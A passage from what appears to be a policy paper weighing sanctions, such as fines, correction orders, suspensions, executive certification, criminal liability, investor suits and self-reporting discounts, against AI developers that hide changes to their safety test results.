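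If AI developers faced similar losses, a small fine might deter them as long as it made the misconduct public. But the comparison may not hold for safety ratings. In a 2005 study of companies that broke environmental rules, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that the companies' market value fell by about as much as they paid in legal penalties, so there was little sign of a reputational loss. One explanation is that false accounts harm people who do business with the company, while pollution mostly harms outsiders.

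A hidden change to a hacking threshold could be more like pollution, because the victims of an attack might never have used the developer's products. The developer's customers might even prefer a model with fewer restrictions. Business customers would have more reason to leave if they concluded that the developer's other test results were also unreliable.

### Other sanctions

The simplest alternative to a fine is an order to correct the record. The developer would have to restore the score of 63, switch the monitoring back on and republish every rating that relied on the changed test, much as a company restates its accounts after an error. The order would limit further harm, but it is a weak deterrent by itself because a developer that was caught would only have to do what it should have done already.

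Courts can order broader changes. California is suing to make OpenAI introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). New York's original act expressly allowed the Attorney General to seek injunctions, according to Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), but the amended penalty section mentions only fines. The state might still obtain an injunction under its general law against persistent illegal conduct.

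#### Losing the right to rate models

If a developer hid a change, a regulator could also stop it from rating its own models. For two years, say, each of its new models would count as High until an outside evaluator concluded otherwise. This would take away the discretion the developer had misused, and nobody would need to estimate how much it had gained from hiding the change. The penalty would also grow with the number of models the developer wanted to release.

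Unlike bank supervisors, AI regulators have no standard method to fall back on, so they would have to assign a default rating of High instead. The sanction would also require enough qualified evaluators, and a long wait for evaluation could turn it into a ban on new products.

#### Suspending a model

Stopping sales can cost a developer more than any fine in the state laws. If a model brought in $20 million a day, a ten-day suspension would delay or eliminate $200 million of revenue. Under its July 2026 regulation, the Commission can take urgent interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must make a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects.

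Suspending sales of a model is appropriate when missing monitoring leaves people exposed to attacks. It is harder to justify as punishment for a late changelog, because customers who rely on the model would suffer too. A regulator may therefore hesitate to suspend sales, and developers may then take the threat less seriously. Allowing sales to continue with the monitoring switched on would usually protect the public with less disruption.

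#### Personal certification

A fine on a company falls mainly on its shareholders, while the managers who approved the change may already have received credit for a successful launch. Requiring those managers to certify the report personally would put some of the risk on them. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US-listed company must certify its financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the offence is wilful.

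An AI developer's certificate could state that the report lists every change to thresholds, tasks, scoring rules and interpretations since the previous report. Executives would probably ask the staff who run each test to sign similar statements, so someone would have to check whether the task list still contained 100 tasks. The senior officer's certificate proposed in RAISE Act 2.0 would not specifically cover the list of changes.

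Proving what an executive knew can be difficult. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive charged with false certification under the 2002 law. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though several of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. Certification may therefore do more to improve internal checks than to put executives in prison.

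#### Criminal liability

Criminal liability for AI companies and their managers, an option under study in Australia, could apply to people who did not sign anything. The threat of prison may deter managers who would treat a fine as a business expense. But prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and experts can honestly disagree about whether eight tasks had leaked. A criminal offence would work better if it covered only clear acts, such as destroying test records or knowingly giving a regulator a false score. If it also covered disputed judgements, employees might avoid writing down their doubts, which would make investigations harder.

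#### Lawsuits by investors

Investors have had a new way to punish misleading safety claims since November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading publicly. Under the main US rule against securities fraud, they would have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important, and that this caused their loss. People who bought shares covered by a public offering's documents generally do not need to prove intent if those documents contained a material error.

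Investor lawsuits do not depend on a regulator's budget, and the lawyers who bring them can be well funded. However, these lawsuits protect investors rather than the public. If a hidden change raised profits and the share price never fell, investors would have no loss to claim. The company also pays most settlements, directly or through insurance, so current shareholders partly compensate former ones.

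### Penalties and honest corrections

A very large fine can make a developer afraid to correct its own mistakes. Suppose the hypothetical developer discovers after a model's release that a scoring error turned 63 into 58, so the model should have been rated High. Nobody outside the company knows. If the fine is $250 million and the chance of punishment is 20%, the expected cost of staying silent is $50 million.

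Halving a $250 million fine for developers that report themselves would not encourage reporting if silent developers have a 20% chance of being punished. A developer that reported itself would pay $125 million for certain, while one that stayed silent would pay $50 million on average. Reporting is cheaper only if the fine is cut by more than 80%, to below $50 million. In general, the discount must be greater than 1 − p, where p is the chance that a silent developer is punished, so a 5% chance would require a discount of more than 95%. If a developer that reported itself also had to spend $10 million on monitoring that it could otherwise avoid, the reduced fine in the first example would have to be below $40 million.

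Such generous treatment need not encourage deliberate violations. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can charge people who report themselves roughly what they would expect to pay on average if they stayed silent. Somebody planning a violation then expects to pay about the same either way, and the regulator saves the cost of an investigation. For the developer in the original example, that amount is $50 million, the same as its gain from removing the rating.

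This suggests a rule under which a developer that promptly reports its own unapproved change would give up any profit from it but pay no further fine. A developer could not gain by cheating and then confessing after a profitable launch. One that made an honest mistake might have gained very little, and so would owe very little.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar policy for companies that find and report their own violations. It can waive the entire punitive part of the penalty if a company discovers the problem through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days and meets other conditions, including correcting the violation promptly. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule, and companies with repeated violations do not qualify. A disclosure deadline would be particularly important for AI because a three-month delay could last for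 most of a model's commercial life.

Studies of that policy show two limits. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that companies were more likely to report themselves when regulators were watching them closely, so leniency can supplement inspections but not replace them. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that companies mostly reported minor violations, such as missing paperwork. AI developers might similarly report mislabelled charts but not a lost High rating. An auditor could check for this by comparing self-reports with the errors it found independently.

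Current AI laws give developers little certainty that reporting their own violations would reduce the penalty. SB 53 has no discount for self-reporting, although the Attorney General can decide not to sue and a court could treat a promptly corrected violation as less severe. Article 101 of the EU AI Act, which covers fines for general-purpose models, does not mention self-reporting, although national authorities must consider it when setting fines for other breaches of the Act. Article 101 does require the Commission to take account of commitments made under a code of practice, so a developer could argue that prompt disclosure under the Code should reduce its fine.

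Developers also need protection when they are unsure whether a correction requires approval. If a wrong guess could lead to a $250 million fine, the safest choice might be to leave the leaked tasks in the test, or never to look for leaks. The law could rule out a fine if the developer disclosed the correction at once and kept its existing safeguards in place until the regulator decided.
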